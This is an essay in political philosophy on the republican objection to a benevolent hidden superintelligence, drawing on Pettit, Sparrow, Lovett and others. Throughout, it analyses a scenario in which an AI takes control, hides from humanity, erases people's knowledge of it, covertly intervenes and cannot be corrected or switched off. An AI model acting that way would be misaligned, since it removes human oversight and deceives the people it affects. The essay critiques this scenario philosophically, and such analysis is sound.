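# The republican objection to a benevolent hidden superintelligence

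## The hidden guardian and the republican idea of freedom

The republican objection to a benevolent hidden superintelligence is an argument in political philosophy. A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds human beings in nearly every kind of thinking. The objection holds that if such a system could intervene in people's lives whenever it chose, they would be unfree, even if it wished them well, they knew nothing about it, and it never acted. The argument draws on a tradition that goes back to the Roman republic and that the philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner have revived in recent decades. Members of this tradition, whom philosophers call republicans in a sense unrelated to any political party, hold that being free means having no master.

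### The protector god and the hidden guardian

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) described such a superintelligence, which he called a "protector god". It is nearly omniscient and omnipotent. It raises human happiness only through interventions that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. It watches everything people do and works through nudges too small for them to notice. Tegmark suggests that such a system, on learning in the 1930s what Hitler intended, could have killed him by giving him a stroke. It could avert an accidental nuclear war through an event that everyone would attribute to luck, or plant ideas for useful inventions in people's minds while they slept. Tegmark imagines that such a system might come about if its builders handed it control and it then hid itself and erased people's knowledge of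 it.

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes the twelve futures in Tegmark's book for the Future of Life Institute. The one closest to the protector god is the "benevolent dictator", in which everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. Both systems aim at human happiness. The dictator meets basic needs flawlessly, whereas the protector god stays out of sight to try to let people feel that their lives have meaning and purpose.

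Tegmark lists several drawbacks. Some religious people would object to a machine that competes with their god. To stay hidden, the system would have to let some preventable suffering happen, much as the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park acted on only a fraction of the submarine attacks they knew about in advance. People would also be limited to technology they could reinvent and understand themselves. Tegmark does not list a loss of freedom. He writes instead of "perceived freedom", which makes people happier overall, but republicans would say that these people are not actually free.

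Tegmark leaves some features of the case open, so this section states the objection against a more specific version, called the hidden guardian. The guardian is kind and far more capable than humanity, and no human being can overrule it, correct it or switch it off. Nobody knows that it exists, whereas in Tegmark's version some people believe in it. It interferes in people's lives only when it judges that they would consent, and it alone makes that judgment. This consent is hypothetical, meaning the agreement people would give if asked under specified conditions, rather than agreement they have given. The guardian cannot ask them without revealing itself. Replacing happiness with consent as the guardian's standard makes the objector's task harder, since a guardian that overrode people's wishes to make them happier would be open to much simpler complaints.

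The guardian comes in two versions. The first watches for centuries, ready to act, but never finds an occasion, so history runs exactly as it would have without it. The second occasionally intervenes, for example by making an order go astray or a researcher's files vanish. Most people would see at once how the second guardian might take away someone's freedom. Republicans say the first might do so too, and their argument starts from Roman slavery.

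### The slave of a kindly master

Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on the will of a *dominus*, or master. They contrasted the slave with the *liber*, or free person, who could choose as they wished across a standard range of choices, under the protection of the law, whatever anyone else wanted them to do. A slave did not have this standing, even if the master granted them a great deal of latitude.

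This is why republicans keep returning to the example of a slave with a kindly master. Pettit described it to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*. The master is gentle and easy to fool, and he leaves the slave almost entirely alone. The slave does nearly anything he likes from day to day, but the Romans still considered him unfree because he could do so only while the master let him.

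Roman writers applied this idea to rulers too. In Cicero's *On the Republic* (in English on the classics site Attalus), the general Scipio grants that kingship is the best of the simple forms of government, so long as the king's justice and perfect wisdom keep the citizens safe. But he says that a people under such a king lacks liberty, because liberty means having no master, rather than having a just one. (The manuscript breaks off mid-sentence there, and an editor restored the last few words.) In *Philippics* 8.12, a speech against Mark Antony, Cicero says slavery is miserable because even a master who is not a tyrant could become one if he chose.

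Seventeenth-century English writers adopted this view. In *Discourses*, Algernon Sidney equated liberty with "independency upon the Will of another" and scorned the idea that a people could be free by the grace of its king. If that were freedom, he wrote, Magna Carta should have included a clause making it valid only for as long as the king liked. Pettit reminded Mounk that the American colonists had a similar grievance in the 1760s. When Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a hated tax, it declared that it had every right to impose such taxes, so the colonists were rid of the tax but still had a master, though now a kindly one.

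The rival account is freedom as non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin defended in the twentieth century. On this account a person is free to the extent that nobody interferes with her choices, so the kindly master's slave has a good deal of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out further consequences of this account. The kindly master's slave is freer than a cruel master's slaves. A slave who learns to read his master's moods, and so stays on his good side, becomes freer as his insight improves. A colony that its imperial rulers mostly ignore becomes less free if it wins independence and its own government starts passing laws. Republicans agree that the slave who reads his master well is better off for it, but they deny that he is any freer.

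Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, uses Berlin's image of options as doors to show where the disagreement lies. Berlin held that in a free choice every door must be open, even those a person doesn't want to go through, because otherwise a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison. Pettit agrees, but adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. All the doors are open and the person goes through whichever she prefers, but only with the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit calls this standby control, and republicans hold that a choice is free only if every door is open and no one has such control over them.

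The hidden guardian is a doorkeeper to all of humanity. On Berlin's account, it takes no freedom from anyone if it never intervenes, and if it intervenes occasionally, only those interventions reduce freedom. Republicans locate the loss of freedom in the guardian's power to intervene, which is the same in both versions. They need not consider the two versions equally bad, since many republicans also value non-interference to some extent. Pettit thinks it is a useful measure for comparing regimes with equal levels of domination.

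### Domination and the free person

Pettit builds the theory from the single choice, which is a set of options that exclude one another, cover all the possibilities and are up to the person choosing. Another agent interferes in the choice by removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or by credibly threatening to do so. Force can remove an option. A penalty replaces one, because to anyone who cares about a fine, speaking one's mind with a fine is a different option from doing so without one. Deception misrepresents an option, and so does manipulating how a person sees it. An offer that the person can refuse is not interference, since it adds an option and leaves the old ones as they were.

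Several of the protector god's methods clearly count as interference on this definition. Causing a stroke, for example, removes every option the victim had. Planting an invention in a sleeping person's mind is harder to classify, because it gives her an option she did not have before but presumably also leaves her with a false belief about whose idea it was.

A person is dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will, whether or not the agent uses that power. Pettit describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets the staff say what they please at election time. A worker who then speaks up has latitude, but that latitude depends on the employer's indulgence.

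Republicans traditionally called this kind of power arbitrary. Pettit has changed his definition of the word over the years and now tends to write "uncontrolled" instead. Roughly, power is arbitrary if its holder can use it without a check by the people it affects. A master's power can therefore be arbitrary even if he uses it wisely every time.

Domination also comes in degrees. In Pettit's account, the degree depends partly on how difficult and dangerous it would be for an agent to interfere and on how long its advantage lasts. A mugger in an empty street has power over a passer-by for a few minutes and runs some risk of arrest. The hidden guardian's advantage is permanent, and nobody can punish it for anything it does.

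A person can be dominated in some minor choice without being an unfree person. Republicans find domination clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, the choices that a society must secure equally for its members if they are to count as free. Pettit's list for a modern society includes freedom of thought and religion, speech and association, movement, changing one's job, and owning and trading property under accepted rules. Everyone must be able to exercise these liberties at the same time and still get something out of them. Driving on whichever side of the road one likes therefore cannot be a basic liberty. Nor can addressing an assembly whenever one likes, since nobody would enjoy speaking while everybody else spoke too. The list varies with culture and technology, and a citizen of ancient Rome would have expected a different one.

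No society can make its members perfectly secure in these choices, so republicans need a way to tell how much security is enough. Pettit proposes the eyeball test, which says that people have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from the other's power to interfere. Because the test depends on good reason, timidity alone doesn't make someone unfree, and a defiant slave is still unfree even if he fears nobody. The law doesn't have to block every possible intrusion. Pettit accepts that social norms, or just the prospect of being slighted and shunned, can sometimes be enough to keep richer and more powerful people from imposing their will on others.

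### The argument

Put together and applied to the hidden guardian, these ideas give the following argument.

1. A person is unfree if she is subject to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere in her basic liberties, whether or not the agent uses that power.
2. The hidden guardian is an agent with such power over the people it protects.
3. The guardian's estimate of what a person would consent to gives her no control over it.
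4. Neither the guardian's kindness nor its reliability (the degree to which one can expect it never to misuse its power) removes the power.

Therefore, people who live under the hidden guardian are unfree.

Premise 1 summarizes the republican theory of freedom, and together with premise 2 it already implies the conclusion. Premises 3 and 4 respond to two obvious objections that the guardian's defenders could raise to premise 2. One is that people do control the guardian in a sense, because it acts only as they would wish. The other is that a guardian certain never to do wrong has no power worth worrying about.

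*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a claim similar to premise 2 about superintelligence in general, whether or not it hides. It argues that, by Pettit's standard, an artificial agent whose abilities radically exceed those of its overseers has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere simply because of that gap. A central bank is different because legislators can change its mandate and occasionally do. Republicans usually recommend reforming an institution that dominates people, by restructuring its oversight or replacing its officials, but such reforms do not close a gap in ability. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose argument Luck examines, holds that even the best outcome of building a superintelligence would be bad.

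Premise 4 applies the traditional republican argument about the kindly master. The "mirrors for princes", a former genre of advice to rulers, tried to make rulers better people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans instead want the master to be less of a master, which requires either limiting his arbitrary power or making his subjects less dependent on him.

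## What makes a power arbitrary

Republicans do not use "arbitrary" in its everyday sense of random or capricious, because that sense would imply that a slave becomes less dominated by learning to predict his master, which they deny. The everyday sense would also exempt the hidden guardian from premise 1, since the guardian acts only when it judges that people would consent. "Discretionary" is closer to what republicans mean, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it covers too much. Congress leaves the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, a good deal of discretion, and this makes nobody unfree so long as the bank is held accountable for pursuing goals that everyone knows about. Republicans have therefore proposed several more exact definitions.

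### Interests that power must track

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that one agent dominates another if it can interfere "on an arbitrary basis" in some of the choices open to the other. Interference is arbitrary in his sense if nothing forces the interfering agent to track the affected person's interests and ideas, as that person judges them.

A guardian that never misjudged anyone's consent would seem to pass this test. Whenever it interfered, it would do what the person's own view of her interests called for, which no human government has managed. In *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, Pettit (2006) explained why tracking alone is not enough. The philosopher Christopher McMahon had described non-arbitrary interference as interference that tracks people's interests. Pettit replied that it must be "forced to track" them, because power might track people's interests by luck rather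 than because of any social constraint. The guardian's record would come from its character, not from luck in the ordinary sense or from any social constraint, so if its character changed, nothing would stop its interventions from changing too.

The words "as that person judges them" matter just as much. Pettit means the interests that people are disposed to avow, whether or not they ought to avow them. He gives the example of a society where a widely shared religious belief supports husbands' power over their wives, and people are not disposed to avow a common interest in reducing it. A state may see this as domination and still have no authority to act against it. A guardian that quietly undermined such marriages because the wives would be better off would be following its own view of their interests. The same would be true if it reasoned that the wives would agree had they grown up somewhere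 else, unless views they already hold would lead them to say so.

It also matters whose interests a power has to track. In Pettit's account, a state has to track the interests its citizens have in common, whereas a private party who interferes with someone has to track that person's interests. The hidden guardian is hard to classify because it has more power than any state but no public office. In Tegmark's example of a stroke that kills Hitler in the 1930s, the guardian could plausibly argue that the stroke served interests most people shared, but hardly that Hitler would have consented. If the guardian needs the consent of everyone it interferes with, it will often have to refrain from acting, but if it needs only the public's consent, it is acting as a government.

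### The key to the alcohol cabinet

Pettit switched to the word "uncontrolled" in *On the People's Terms* (2012). As Simpson summarizes the newer definition in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), a person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has a power to interfere in it that she does not control, and she controls such a power if others can use it only on terms she imposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a clearer way of putting the same view, but the new wording deals more directly with some cases. Suppose a second, stronger superintelligence would destroy the guardian the moment it went against people's interests as they judge them. That threat would force the guardian to track those interests, so it might pass the 1997 test, although the second machine would not. On the 2012 wording, we don't need to assess the machines separately,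 because people control neither of them.

In Pettit's main example of controlled interference, Andrea wants to drink less, so she gives Bob the key to her alcohol cabinet. She tells him to return it only with twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. One evening she asks for the key and Bob refuses. He interferes with her, because he removes an option she would otherwise have had, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Pettit compares people in Bob's position to the sailors of Ulysses, who kept him tied to the mast, as he had ordered, while he listened to the Sirens.

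Now suppose that Andrea gave no such instructions, and Bob has the key and returns it only at a day's notice because he thinks this is good for her. From outside, the two arrangements look the same, since in both she asks, he refuses, and she gets the key the next evening. But in Simpson's reading of Pettit, the second Bob dominates her, and he would do so equally if he kept the key because she annoyed him. The first Andrea can change the terms if she decides that a day's notice is too long, whereas the second has to persuade Bob. And if the second Bob decides that she should never drink again, or that she should give up sugar as well, he can act on that without asking her.

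This is why Pettit counts paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good, as domination. Even if a paternalist knows more than the person he looks after and wants nothing for himself, her choices depend on what he thinks is good for her. In the 2012 book, Pettit wrote, "Freedom requires independency of the will of others, even the goodwill of others". He still holds that a hindrance can reduce someone's freedom even if it is morally right and she welcomes it.

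The hidden guardian resembles the second Bob more than the first, because nobody gave it any instructions. A defender might reply that the builders in Tegmark's story did, since they hand over control before the system erases people's knowledge of it, and might compare them to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. But Andrea can get her key back at a day's notice, and Ulysses' orders applied only to one stretch of the voyage. The people in Tegmark's story cannot withdraw an instruction they have forgotten, and their grandchildren never gave one.

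A more difficult objection comes from the ethics of care. A nurse or a parent could easily harm the person in their charge, and nobody thinks this alone makes the relationship bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports that Pettit accepts the awkward consequence that, without a state to restrain them, caring parents dominate their children just as uncaring parents do. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman would avoid this result by saying that only actual or attempted arbitrary interference dominates. On that view, the guardian that never acts would dominate no one. Victoria Costa points out that a woman who escapes her husband's interference by charming him or keeping out of his way would then no longer count as dominated, and these are among the cases that drew feminists to the idea of domination.

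Republicans can also deny that the value of family life counts against them. A relationship can be valuable even if some parts of it are not. Children's rights made families better by limiting what parents may do, and although some parental power has to remain, that does not make it good in itself. Unlike the guardian's power, parents' power is also limited by courts, by relatives, and by the fact that children eventually grow up.

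### A check outside the will

If Bob's good intentions do not make Andrea free, she is free only if something else restrains him. Simpson calls this the Externally Controlled Will Requirement. One person's power over another is domination unless something outside the powerful person's will limits it.

Pettit argued that the checks on power must be external because someone who believes it would be wrong to interfere may still do it, out of weakness or malice. Domination therefore ends only when external checks remove the option of interfering, replace it with a more burdensome one, or keep it from coming to mind. (Pettit makes an exception for disabling internal obstacles, such as a phobia.) Simpson observes that republicans can't easily give up this requirement. If a master's own restraint were enough to make his slave free, the kindly master's slave would be free, and the tradition would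 lose its most important example of domination. Simpson ultimately rejects the requirement because he thinks it would leave everybody unfree, whatever their institutions.

The guardian fails the requirement by definition, since only its own will protects people from its power. A defender of the guardian therefore has to challenge the requirement, and some cases make it look too strict. The political scientist Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but who, as everyone knows, only ever beats up black children. By the external standard he dominates all the smaller children equally, since nothing outside his will protects any of them. But many people would say that he dominates only the black children. Humanity under a kind guardian is in a similar position to the white children, exposed to a power that its holder has no wish to use against them.

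Republicans can answer that the black children are much worse off without being more dominated, because domination is not the only bad thing that can happen to a child. This seems right, and the white children do seem to have something to complain about, since they are safe only as long as the bully's prejudices stay as they are. But republicans who give this answer can no longer assume that the people who are dominated most have the most to fear. A defender of the guardian can then ask how much a complaint matters when the person making it has so little to fear.

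Melvin Rogers, who has studied nineteenth-century Black American republicans such as David Walker and Maria W. Stewart, objects for a different reason. Rogers argues that these writers cared about the character of white Americans as well as their power, and that laws limiting what white people could do would not have been enough without a change in how they regarded Black people. His argument does not support the guardian, because he thinks external checks and good character are both necessary, and the guardian offers good character instead of checks.

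### Rules instead of control

Some republicans think a power can stop being arbitrary without people controlling it. Lovett (2012), in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, argues against Pettit that arbitrariness is a matter of procedure. On this account, power is arbitrary unless it is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows. These constraints must also hold when circumstances change. This is close to the traditional idea of the rule of law.

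Lovett supports the view with a story about a society in which one group holds nearly all the power and uses it for its own benefit. The weaker groups cannot challenge this directly, so they ask only that the powerful group's privileges be written down and enforced by independent judges. The powerful agree, since the rules will favour them anyway. Lovett thinks the weaker groups are now less dominated, even though nobody consulted them about the content of the rules. At one stage he said that even apartheid might have stopped being domination if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would still have been oppressive.

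The hidden guardian follows a single rule, which is to interfere only when people would consent, and it follows that rule more faithfully than most officials follow theirs. It still fails on this account in two ways. People don't know the rule, or even that the guardian exists, so it fails the condition that everyone concerned must know what constrains the power. There is also nothing to make the guardian keep to its rule. If it announced itself and published the rule, it would fix only the first failure. If an outside mechanism then enforced the published rule, but people had no say over either the rule or the mechanism, the guardian would still dominate them on Pettit's account but not on Lovett's earlier one.

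Lovett has since moved away from the word "arbitrary", which he considers ambiguous, and writes of suitable control instead. In *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022), almost any public constraint on one person's ability to frustrate another's choices might count as suitable control. Effert, in *Lovett*, a review of the book, explains that Lovett treats people's ability to ignore a power as a sign of such control. Where public restrictions are effective, employers can hire a married woman without wondering whether her husband will try to stop her from working, even though some husbands may still want to. People ignore the hidden guardian even more completely, but because they have never heard of it. Lovett treats the ability to ignore a power as an indicator of suitable control, not as its definition, and in the guardian's case the indicator would mislead.

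In *On the source, site and modes of domination*, Blunt (2015) distinguishes personal sources of power, such as a neighbour's private stock of weapons, from social ones, such as a place in a caste system. Enforced public rules do a lot to restrain the armed neighbour, but they do less where the rules themselves give one group its advantage, as in Lovett's story. The guardian's power is personal, because it comes from its own abilities and not from law or custom. Rules would help most against this kind of power, if anyone were strong enough to enforce them.

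Samuel Arnold and John Harris (2017) take a third position, which they call "interest substantivism" and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They regard it as Pettit's earliest and best view. On this view, whether power is arbitrary depends on whether it tracks the interests of the public, meaning what is good for all citizens as citizens. Neither published rules nor popular control is essential.

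The guardian has its best chance on this view. It still doesn't pass automatically, because people might consent to something that is bad for everyone or refuse something good. But suppose its interventions always serve the public interest. If that is enough to make its power non-arbitrary, then the wise and just king in Cicero's *On the Republic* doesn't dominate his people either, and the account can no longer support the complaint that republicans began with. If something must also guarantee that the power keeps serving the public, the guardian fails, because nothing outside its own will provides that guarantee. Lovett's more general objection to the view is that once we know what the common good is, a worry about domination adds nothing. People also disagree about the common good, so a power that pursues it will always feel to some of them like somebody else's will.

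### Whether the definition contains a moral judgement

Arnold and Harris's view is open to these objections partly because it makes who is free depend on what is good. McMahon thought Pettit's view did the same. On McMahon's reading, interference is arbitrary when it lacks the right kind of moral licence. Where reasonable people disagree about what their common interests require, a proper government procedure has to settle the matter, and whatever it permits counts as non-arbitrary, so republicans would have no grounds for complaining about the result.

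Pettit replied that McMahon had the order of explanation backwards. A tax is non-arbitrary because citizens control it, and their control is also why a suitable procedure is likely to license it. Whether anything forces a power to track people's interests is a question of fact, so people with different values should in principle be able to agree on whether someone is dominated, even if they disagree about how bad it is.

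In 2026 Pettit added a distinction between an *arbitrary power of interference* and a *power of arbitrary interference*. The first is a power that nothing checks, and calling it arbitrary implies no judgement about how anyone uses it. The second is a power to interfere in ways that are themselves arbitrary, which presumably means unreasonable or unjustified. Pettit thinks that critics who confuse the two wrongly conclude that the republican definition of freedom depends on moral judgements.

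The hidden guardian has an arbitrary power of interference because nobody can stop it. Whether it has a power of arbitrary interference is a different question, which requires a theory of which interventions would be unjustified. A defender could argue that averting a nuclear war is never unjustified, and might well be right, but this would not show whether people are free. Keeping moral judgement out of the definition also allows the defender to argue that the guardian's benefits are worth the loss of freedom. If power were arbitrary only when it was unjustified, a justified guardian would take away no freedom, and there would be no loss for its benefits to outweigh.

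Pettit may not be able to keep moral judgement out everywhere. No individual citizen controls a modern state, so he says that citizens control it together and that each must have an equal share of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if this means a fair share, fairness is a moral notion. The guardian does not raise this problem, because people have no share in controlling it, and we can see that without a view about fairness.

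### Adaptation and ingratiation

This explains what republicans mean by an uncontrolled power, but it doesn't yet give anyone who prefers Berlin's account a reason to care about such a power when its holder leaves people alone. In a 2011 article on Berlin, Pettit tried to supply that reason by using one of Berlin's own arguments against him.

Berlin's adaptation argument is that it would be absurd to say a prisoner becomes free by learning to like prison. Pettit uses it against Thomas Hobbes, who held that a person is unfree only when something prevents her from doing what she actually wants to do. On Hobbes's view, a guardian that could plant ideas in people's minds as they slept could set them free by making them like their constraints.

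Pettit extends the argument to ingratiation. Suppose a doorkeeper dislikes a woman and means to shut one of the doors in front of her. On Berlin's account, she becomes free if the doorkeeper comes to like her and leaves the door open, so she could make herself free by flattering him. Pettit finds this as absurd as the prisoner's case. He writes, in a line from the article that Simpson quotes, that nobody becomes free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". If flattery cannot make her free, then her freedom cannot consist in the doorkeeper's goodwill, and she is free only if there is no doorkeeper.

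The two cases are not exactly parallel. The prisoner who learns to like his cell changes only his own attitude, while the woman who wins over the doorkeeper can walk through a door that would otherwise have been shut. Similarly, a prisoner who charms a parole board into releasing him has surely gained some freedom. Pettit can reply that the prisoner has gained much less if the board can call him back whenever it likes. That is probably true, but the reply will only convince someone who already accepts that an unused power reduces freedom.

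Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend versions of the rival account, think it can explain what is wrong with flattery without Pettit's notion of domination. A slave who must fawn on his master to go to market cannot both go to market and refrain from fawning, so on their account he is less free than someone who can do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both philosophers among those who suspect that non-domination is only an obscure name for secure non-interference.

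The hidden guardian is an unusually good test of this dispute. Nobody flatters a guardian they have never heard of, and they can go to market without showing it any deference. On Carter and Kramer's method, people therefore lose no combination of actions if the guardian never intervenes and never would have, whatever they chose to do. Pettit still counts everyone as unfree. But his own argument also has less force here, because it depended on the absurdity of someone winning her freedom by flattery, and nobody can try to win the hidden guardian's goodwill, which they already have. To apply premise 1 to this case, republicans have to rely on the idea behind the kindly master, that a person who can act only because someone else allows it is not free, and hold that this remains true when she doesn't know she needs permission.

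## Whether a friendly superintelligence would be a master

Premise 2 is that the hidden guardian is an agent with uncontrolled power over people's basic liberties. Sparrow (2023) defends a similar claim in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, although he has in mind a superintelligence that people know about.

### The pets of a kind owner

Sparrow begins with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who told *Life* magazine in 1970 that once computers got control, people would survive "at their sufferance", and that with luck the machines might keep them as pets. Many who take this prospect seriously have concentrated on the "Friendly AI problem", which is how to make sure that a superintelligence goes on caring about human interests. Sparrow argues that solving this problem would leave the power relation unchanged. A kind owner may give a pet the run of the house, but can take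 it away at any time.

One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere with people only when this was in their interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power which serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. He relies on a passage in *Republicanism* where Pettit says a decision need not be arbitrary if people can contest it more or less effectively.

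A defender might then change the design, so that the AI asks people what they want, listens to their deliberations and carries out what they decide. Sparrow thinks there is something in this, and he accepts that AI can often be a tool for reaching goals that people have set. But he holds that power must be "hostage to reason", which makes two demands on a government. It has to listen, and justify what it does in terms that citizens accept. It also has to be stoppable if they remain unconvinced, and in the last resort they must be able to overthrow it. An attentive superintelligence could meet the demand to listen. It could not meet the demand to be stoppable, because the literature on superintelligence takes it for granted that such a system could thwart human attempts to limit its power. That is why its authors want it to be friendly in the first place. Only the machine's own wishes would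 protect people from it, and Sparrow concludes that they would be unfree. (He also considers a machine built so that it could never want to harm anyone, but doubts that we could build one.)

This step assumes that superior intelligence brings superior power, but it does not necessarily do so. A brilliant prisoner may have little power over her guards. The case of the hidden guardian does not depend on this assumption, because the guardian is powerful by definition, but a real superintelligence might start out with legal and physical limits. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* examines such a system. The system's authority covers only a specified domain, and human institutions may suspend or dissolve it and must periodically reauthorize it. The paper argues that a right to override the system is not enough if people lack the practical ability to use it.

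The same paper points out that Pettit developed his theory for agents of roughly comparable intelligence, so it doesn't explain what it would mean to contest the decisions of something far more capable than everyone who contests them. This is a serious problem for anyone designing a remedy, but it does little to help the guardian's defenders, because people have no control over the hidden guardian, whatever control over a superintelligence would involve.

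Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk that AI research will lead to a superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt the research that might produce one. He admits he struggles to form an opinion on how real the risk is. He also allows that people should perhaps agree to become AI's pets in some circumstances, a possibility that Morgan Luck's reply develops.

Unlike the verdict on pets, the call to halt research depends on probability. For Pettit, an existing agent that could interfere with someone dominates that person, however unlikely it is to interfere. The possibility that such an agent might come to exist should worry people only to the extent that it is probable. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, people face a risk of domination and can reasonably ask how large it is. Once it exists and has the power to interfere with them, they have a master, however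 friendly it is.

### What carries over to the hidden guardian

Parts of Sparrow's case apply only to an AI that people know about. He predicts that people would pander to it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it would respond. Neither would happen under the hidden guardian. He also applies Pettit's eyeball test, which is awkward to apply to something nobody knows exists. The advice to halt research would come too late, since the guardian already exists.

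The central steps of the republican objection apply to a hidden guardian. It has power over people, nobody can stop it, and its kindness changes neither fact. It meets Sparrow's demands less well than an openly friendly AI would, because it can listen to every conversation on Earth but cannot justify itself to anyone without revealing that it exists.

The comparison with pets fits a hidden guardian less well. A dog knows who feeds it, but people under a hidden guardian are more like deer in a forest whose warden they have never seen. Many people who would hate to be a pet might not mind being one of the deer. The steps of Sparrow's argument still apply to people under a hidden guardian, but the pet comparison no longer makes the conclusion much more intuitive.

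### Machines without a will

Sparrow mostly takes for granted that a superintelligence can be a master. But republicans hold that only agents can dominate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A storm or a disease can ruin someone's life, but it dominates her only metaphorically. If the guardian is more like a storm than an agent, premise 2 is false, however powerful the guardian is.

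Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, use this restriction to argue that republicans should welcome automation in government. Their examples are cameras that issue traffic tickets and algorithms that decide on bail or detect tax evasion. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has wide discretion. In their view, the people searched are subject to the officer's will, even if citizens adopted the rule democratically and can appeal its use. An automated system has no will or intentions, and nobody's fate depends on its mood or on whether they showed it enough deference. They conclude that, on Pettit's account, such a system cannot dominate anyone.

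If every artificial system lacked a will and so could not dominate anyone, republicans would have no complaint against the guardian. But Sparks and Jayaram set aside, in a footnote, highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will" because it is remote from their concerns. The footnote qualifies their claim that it makes no sense to resent an automated process, but the same exception should apply to their claim about domination, which also rests on the machine's lack of a will.

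They also consider the objection that an automated system may simply transmit the will of whoever designed or deployed it, and agree that it can. Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, and customers can neither contest its decisions nor influence the people who run the bank. The algorithm then encodes the bankers' interests, and automation has not made the customers any freer.

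Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, finds domination of this kind in the algorithms behind social media and digital advertising. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred and genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and the company could choose whether to block the material. Elon Musk, who owns the social network X, complied with demands from Turkey's leaders to censor some content before an important election. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to aim political advertisements at voters in the United States and Britain. The people affected had no direct way to hold the platforms or the outsiders who used them to account. Hamilton thinks this would make them unfree even if nobody had misused the power.

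One of Hamilton's less convincing examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't give the surprise away. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. The shopper does change his behaviour because of what the algorithm might do, but a spoiled surprise hardly affects a basic liberty.

Hamilton sometimes writes that the algorithms themselves can interfere with people at will. His main cases do not need this claim, because they all involve companies, executives or foreign actors who use the algorithms. His remedies also largely target these users of the technology. He wants the public to have more control over what the algorithms show them, and he wants supranational institutions that can hold technology companies to account. The hidden guardian has no company behind it, and its builders, if it had any, have died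 or forgotten that it exists, so if it dominates people, it must do so in its own right.

### What makes something a dominating agent

Pettit defines an agent as a system that can achieve a goal robustly, meaning across variations in its environment, while its representations of that environment guide it. The system has to be generally reliable but need not always succeed. The definition does not mention flesh, feelings or consciousness. In another paper, Pettit uses the example of a robot that sets bottles upright. The robot has to register the size, shape and position of each bottle and adjust its movements to suit.

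We can treat a machine as an agent without treating it as a person. In *Artificial agents among us*, Laukyte argues that artificial agents should have rights similar to those of group agents if they meet the same conditions of agency. Republicans don't have to decide whether machines should have rights, because a machine could be someone's master without having any.

The bottle robot is an agent but not a master, because a master must also be able to interfere in people's choices more or less at will. Pettit adds that it must know that it can. A woman who has inherited the building her neighbours rent, but hasn't heard about it yet, has what Pettit calls a material power over them. She does not yet dominate them, because she cannot use that power until she learns of the inheritance. On his account, it doesn't matter whether the neighbours know about the power or what kind of agent holds it.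 By contrast, the philosopher Niko Kolodny's rival complaint, about ranking as someone's inferior, applies only between natural persons.

Pettit also separates agents that make plans from agents that only follow ready-made ones. For example, a local council works out what to do about dangers to the public as they arise, while the lifesavers it hires have a plan for each of a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a rip current. The difference affects an agent's power, because an agent cannot deliberately do something if it has no plan for it and cannot make one. Even so, the lifesavers would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

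### The guardian as a planner

Tegmark's protector god easily meets these conditions. To prevent a nuclear war, it might have to cut a cable one year and delay a general's car the next, so it pursues the same goal by whatever means suit the circumstances. It must also know its own power, because to consider whether people would consent to an intervention, it has to represent that intervention as something it could carry out. The guardian that never acts must know its power too, because it can only be ready to act if it knows what it could do.

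A defender might object that a machine has no real beliefs or desires, however intelligently it behaves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett does say that an agent must be able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. But if these required consciousness, states and corporations would presumably not have them either. Republicans regard both as agents that can dominate, and protecting people from the state has always been one of their main concerns, so they could not require consciousness without giving up much of their theory.

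### The guardian as a mechanism

Suppose instead that the builders left behind a device that stops every nuclear warhead from exploding, always in the same way, no matter who launches it or why. Physicists might describe the effect as a law of nature. The device takes an option away from governments, but it cannot favour one country over another, and it does not know that it is doing anything. If it has sensors and a stock response, it may count as a very simple plan-following agent, but it has no plan for anything except warheads. Pettit similarly points out that drivers can collectively avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but that this gives them no plan for collectively attacking cyclists.

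The device is therefore not a master, but its builders may be masters for as long as they can alter it. After their deaths it would be more like an inherited law. Sparks and Jayaram report that Kolodny looks favourably on such laws because we have no continuing social relations with the dead, so they cannot be our superiors. People living with the device would have fewer options, just as people living next to a mountain range do, but they would not have a master.

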